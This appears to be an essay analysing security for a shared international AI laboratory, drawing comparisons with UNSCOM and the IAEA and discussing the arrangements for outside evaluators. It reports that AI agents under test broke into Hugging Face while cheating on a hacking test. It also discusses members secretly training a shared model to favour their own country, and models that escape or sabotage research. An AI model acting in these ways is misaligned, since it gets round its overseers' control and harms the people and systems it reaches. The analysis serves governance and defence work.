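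Encryption gives limited protection against a host state. Some chips can keep weights encrypted until they are inside the processor, but according to Thiergart and colleagues, the makers of commercial chips don't claim to protect them against physical attack. The host could get at the hardware more easily than any other attacker. Tamper-proof seals and foreign guards inside the building would make a secret attack harder but wouldn't stop an open one.

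A small neutral country would have a weaker intelligence service and less reason to seize the laboratory, but it would also be less able to catch foreign intelligence officers, as the Dutch did in a hotel car park in 2018. It still looks safer than a host that may itself spy on the laboratory, provided that larger members can send their own guards and check one another's.

### Where the UNSCOM comparison fails

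The UNSCOM case is less relevant to a shared AI laboratory than its fame suggests, because the United States used UNSCOM as cover to collect information about Iraq. Members spying on a laboratory would want what the laboratory itself had made, as A. Q. Khan wanted Urenco's centrifuge designs when he worked for its Dutch subcontractor.

The antennas in Iraq were useful only while they kept working, so American intelligence had a reason to keep UNSCOM in place. A government that wants model weights needs to steal them only once, and can run its copy even if the laboratory closes the next day. Exposure ended some of the spying through UNSCOM, but it would come too late to recover stolen weights.

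A member might also alter a shared model instead of stealing it. If its intelligence service secretly trained the model to favour its country's interests, every other member would be using the altered version. Thiergart and colleagues want to protect models against hidden alterations as well as theft. There is no parallel to such tampering in UNSCOM's history, so the laboratory would have to take its precautions from computer security.

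The laboratory would have an easier task in other ways. UNSCOM's inspectors worked in a hostile country with equipment that stood in the open, and the UN has to admit delegates from every member state to its headquarters. A laboratory can choose its site, design its rooms for secrecy and turn visitors away. It also doesn't need its members' intelligence to do its research, so it wouldn't have to make the bargain that drew UNSCOM close to the CIA, unless it wanted help with security.

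The IAEA is a closer match for a shared AI laboratory, since governments wanted the agency's own files. But a list of inspectors' questions helps one state for a limited time, while any state with enough chips could use a copied model.

### The case for letting members see inside

Some penetration might be harmless or even useful. A government that had given up its own advanced AI programme would worry that another member was secretly misusing the laboratory. If its agents inside reported no misuse, it would have less reason to restart its programme. On this view, a laboratory full of spies could be more stable than a secure one, because no member could surprise the rest.

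Anthropic's policy contains the related idea that states and companies under a credible safety regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". Security could then focus on attackers outside the regime. But Anthropic was writing about rules for a whole industry and did not suggest that members should have copies of one another's models.

The objection is that spying gives members the capability as well as reassurance. A member with its own copy of the model could misuse it undetected. Other thieves could also steal that copy, which may be less well guarded than the original. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that stolen weights could wipe out years of technological advantage and worsen races between countries. If the shared arrangement collapsed into a race, every member with a secret copy would start with the laboratory's best model.

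Members can get most of the reassurance they need without access to the model weights. They need to know which models the laboratory is training, how much computing it uses and who has given the models instructions. The laboratory could show every member the same records and let members' inspectors check the machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes keeping weights at a few sites, with security that another party can verify. The records would still reveal something about research methods, so the laboratory would have to decide how much detail to release. But this access would remove one legitimate motive for spying and give small members the same view of the laboratory as members with large intelligence services.

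### AI systems that can hack

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cyberattack. With suitable tools, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without anyone directing the individual steps. OpenAI released the model two days later with a *Safety overview* (2026) that described stronger protections against misuse.

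This weakens an assumption behind the security levels. RAND ranked attackers by their resources, including skilled people, and only a few states can employ a thousand expert hackers. A state with an unrestricted model of this kind would need far fewer. Middle-sized members, which might otherwise have been a threat only at SL3 or SL4, could become much more dangerous. Since the laboratory would have the best models, it might be able to use them to find and repair flaws before attackers found them, but it would have to stop members from using those models to search for the same flaws.

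The models could also break the laboratory's rules. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test of hacking skill, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to escape or sabotage research as another kind of insider. The isolation that keeps a spy from sending weights out would also hinder such a model, but their draft contains no measures designed specifically for this threat.

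### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies and study the safety of their models. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that several AI companies also signed a White House document that month, pledging to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. These evaluators resemble loaned staff because they work beside the company's employees and see confidential material but belong to another organisation.

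According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, AI companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. Negotiators discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone from working inside two companies at once.

Anthropic's first arrangement with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has similar limits. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reported in October that six METR staff had moved in, with nearly the same access as employees who assess risk. They can't normally see how the models are built, because METR also works for other companies. They also may not share their work with other METR staff, even those on other Anthropic projects. METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may remove certain kinds of confidential detail, but METR may say publicly if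 it thinks the cuts are excessive.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, was to send six people for four months. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI confirms it or they can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but argued that they gave less than the employee-level access OpenAI had promised.

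Such terms are stricter than the agreements UNSCOM's inspectors signed, and a shared laboratory could borrow several of them. Evaluators are also supposed to report to outsiders, so the rules can specify exactly what they may pass on. But a company can protect its secrets by keeping evaluators away from the design of its models, whereas a member state's inspectors might need to see that design to check for a hidden alteration.

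Evaluators can also have a conflict of loyalty because of who pays them. Tom's Guide reported that Anthropic would pay the consulting firm Accenture for its evaluation, although the two companies already had a joint business. It also reported that a group of evaluators had objected to such ties in an open letter. Government funding would make evaluators less dependent on the companies, and Anthropic planned to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support evaluators and protect their independence. In a shared laboratory, however, an evaluator paid by a member government would be in the same position as staff on loan from that government, so the laboratory would have to choose evaluators itself and pay them from a common fund.
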